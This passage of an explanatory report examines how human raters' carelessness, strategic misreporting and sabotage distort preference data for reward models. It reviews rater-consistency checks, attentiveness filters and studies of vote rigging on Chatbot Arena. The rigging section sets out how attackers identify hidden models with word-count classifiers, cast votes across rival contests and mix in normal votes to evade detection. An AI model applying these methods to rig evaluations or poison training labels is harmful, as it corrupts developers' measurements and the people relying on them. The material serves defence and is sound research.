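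|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Same choice, except on close calls | Few errors | No change |
| Carelessness | Often a different choice | Many errors | No change |
| Strategic misreporting | Same choice | Errors only where they help a favourite | Labels change |
| Sabotage | Same choice | Errors on the saboteur's targets | False labels continue |

A developer can detect careless raters by repeating questions, but not strategic ones. In the five-rater example, the A-raters who bury B report a consistent ranking and would give the same labels if asked again, so to the developer they look like people who honestly prefer C to B.

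A better test would be to tell raters different rules. A developer could tell a random half of the raters that the response with the best average win rate will shape the model, and tell the other half that each label decides only between the two responses shown. Both groups would need to know that A is a candidate. Honest and careless raters would answer the same way in both groups, while strategic raters would have a reason to mark B down only in the first. If B beat C 85% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, the developer would need about 700 raters per group, each comparing B and C once, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

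Both groups should label at the same time, because honest raters' standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies votes on a public website where people judge the same fixed models over many months without seeing the models' names. It attributes changes in the votes to rising standards. Under approval voting, rising standards would look just like raters strategically withholding approval.

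### When users know what the algorithm watches

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with a custom-built music player. The researchers told participants different things about how its recommendation algorithm worked. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much of it.

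A listener who presses "like" more often may just be honestly expressing a real preference in the way that counts. Ignoring content they like is closer to misreporting, and resembles withholding approval from an acceptable response. The listeners also had more to gain than most raters do, because their feedback shaped their own recommendations. A rater's labels are pooled with those of many other people and may train a model the rater never uses. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to what they know about a rule, but it doesn't show how many raters would misreport their preferences when training a reward model.

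### What repeated questions reveal

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be "non-attitudes", answers with no real opinion behind them. They classed another 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

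PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference.

Most of this looks like carelessness or weak opinions. A strategic rater gains nothing by giving three different scores to the same greeting.

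Carelessness does less damage than strategy if it affects all comparisons equally. If 10% of the labels in the five-rater example were coin tosses, the expected win rates of A, B and C would move from 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.59, 0.68 and 0.23. The order would stay the same, because random labels pull every win rate towards one half by the same proportion. Rankings from real data are more fragile when options are nearly tied or some pairs come up more often than others. In a test on leaderboard data, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that making 10% of the votes apathetic could move two of three models by five places. It also points out that a single apathetic vote often looks the same as an honest vote on a close call, so a developer has to look for apathetic users instead.

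Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. If careful raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, requiring at least 15 matches in 20 repeated comparisons would reject about 98% of raters who choose at random and only 1% of careful raters.

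More thorough checks cost more. The researchers estimate that rewording some items brings the added cost to 15–25%, and a full programme with interviews and retests after one to two weeks adds 50% or more. The interviews matter because consistency checks can't detect raters who consistently apply different meanings of "helpful". Consistency checks also miss raters who lie consistently.

### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

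Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This result is not evidence of manipulation.

They did not base this filter on repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random.

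A rater with a low ratio gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio, then simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

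The result shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the combined verdict stricter as well as less noisy. Some labels may have changed only because half as many raters were used, since a smaller pool can change the outcome of a close vote. Comparing the results with those from random halves of the raters would show how many. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

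The filter doesn't test raters' motives and could even favour manipulators. Suppose a campaigner wants the model to refuse every question on one theme and scores all five prompts on it at 100. These scores have zero variance, so the campaigner appears consistent. A careful rater who distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones might give scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If that rater's scores on other themes are equally spread out, the rater's ratio is about 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The filter would keep the campaigner and probably discard the careful rater.

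### Rigging a public leaderboard

The clearest evidence on deliberate manipulation concerns Chatbot Arena, the public website used in the study of rising standards. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as reward training does, but it scores whole models instead of individual responses.

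Hiding the models' names gives limited protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested 22 models and found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. In a simulation based on past votes, an attacker needed 696 votes to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first. Because Arena chooses models at random, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to get enough contests that included Gemini. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

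An attacker can avoid much of that search by also voting in contests between other models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes. When the attacker knew the models' identities and cast 20,000 new votes, voting only in the target's own contests raised it by about four places on average. Choosing votes in all contests to help the target raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in a contest, the second method raised it by five or six places. Like burying, this works because a vote between two rivals can change how each compares with a third.

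Filtering helped only partly. One of Min and colleagues' filters discards any vote for a model that, based on past results, has less than a 30% chance of winning that contest. The better attacks still gained six or seven places. In reward training, such a filter would also discard labels from honest minorities. In the Pell Grant example, it would discard every label from the 20% of students who want the assistant to mention the grant.

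Another defence is to look for users whose votes differ from the normal pattern. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time could cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank.

Both rigging studies ran simulations instead of manipulating the live leaderboard. In early 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. It already limited how fast users could vote and screened for bots and malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot checks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes another weakness. Arena tells model providers when testing begins and which aliases their models will have, and a provider could use that information to find and promote its own model.

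Outsiders may also have a financial motive to rig votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a security company's blog post, describes a betting market on which company will lead Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. A listing by Struct, *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*, shows $77,500 of trading on whether a new Claude model would enter the leaderboard with a score of at least 1530. Someone with a large bet could profit from rigged votes regardless of which model is better. That would be sabotage in the sense used here, and no change to the voting rule would make such a person vote honestly.

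### Filtering feedback from ordinary users

Repeated questions are hard to use with a chatbot's customers, who write their own prompts and don't have to answer carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a different check for products that sometimes show two responses and ask which is better. The developer generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time.

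Let μ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive user chooses the stronger model's response. Cai and Li assume that user j chooses it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2),

where ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for a fully attentive user. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across all users. The developer then trains only on labels from users above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improves the trained model.

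The developer needs outside information about μ, because users' choices alone don't show whether the models differ only slightly or the users are inattentive. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a user with attentiveness 0.2 and μ = 1 both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ.

The method can misclassify disagreement as carelessness. Suppose μ is 0.7, half of all users are fully attentive, and the other half choose at random. The table shows what the model would infer about three users after 20 comparisons each.

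| Times the user chose the stronger model | Estimated chance that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 84% |
| 10 of 20 | 15% |
| 6 of 20 | 0.6% |

The third user may have carefully chosen the weaker model's answers because they were shorter or less preachy, yet the method rates this user as less likely to be attentive than someone who splits their choices evenly. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. They suggest grouping users when μ varies, but the developer would first have to recognise the dissenters as a group. A strategic user who answers honestly on most prompts and lies about one political topic would probably pass as attentive.

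### Opportunity and motive in three settings

The risk of strategic misreporting depends on what raters can see and what they want. The comparison below is based on these two factors, not on measured rates of misreporting.

| Setting | Opportunity | Motive | Likeliest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | See assigned pairs, often without knowing the rule or the other responses | Usually earn the same whichever response wins | Carelessness |
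| Users of a product | Choose their own prompts and may have several accounts | Want the product to suit them | Careless clicks, with some strategy |
| Public consultations | Can see the full list of options and the rule | Care about the result and can organise | Coordinated misreporting |

Contractors have more reason to work quickly than to bury a rival response. But if their employer pays them for agreeing with other raters, they gain by guessing the majority's answer, which hides honest disagreement. A contractor with strong political views, or one paid by an outside group, has the same motive as an activist but sees only the assigned pairs.

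Product users have more control because they can keep asking about topics they care about. The music experiment suggests that some would change their feedback if they knew how the company used it. But one user has little influence over a model trained on millions of people's labels, so strategic feedback makes most sense when users organise or when the system personalises its answers.

People have the strongest motive and the best opportunity to vote strategically in public consultations, such as those on the principles a chatbot should follow. Organisers normally have to publish the options and the voting rule to keep the process fair. A campaign group can then tell its supporters how to vote, and may need only a modest share of the ballots to overturn a close result.

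An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. Experiments with deliberately corrupted preference data don't show how common manipulation is among real raters, because the researchers usually plant the false labels themselves. Consultations would be a good place to measure it. Organisers could randomly assign a voting rule to each question, announce it in advance, and check whether people with the same stated favourite rank its closest rival lower when the rule rewards them for doing so.
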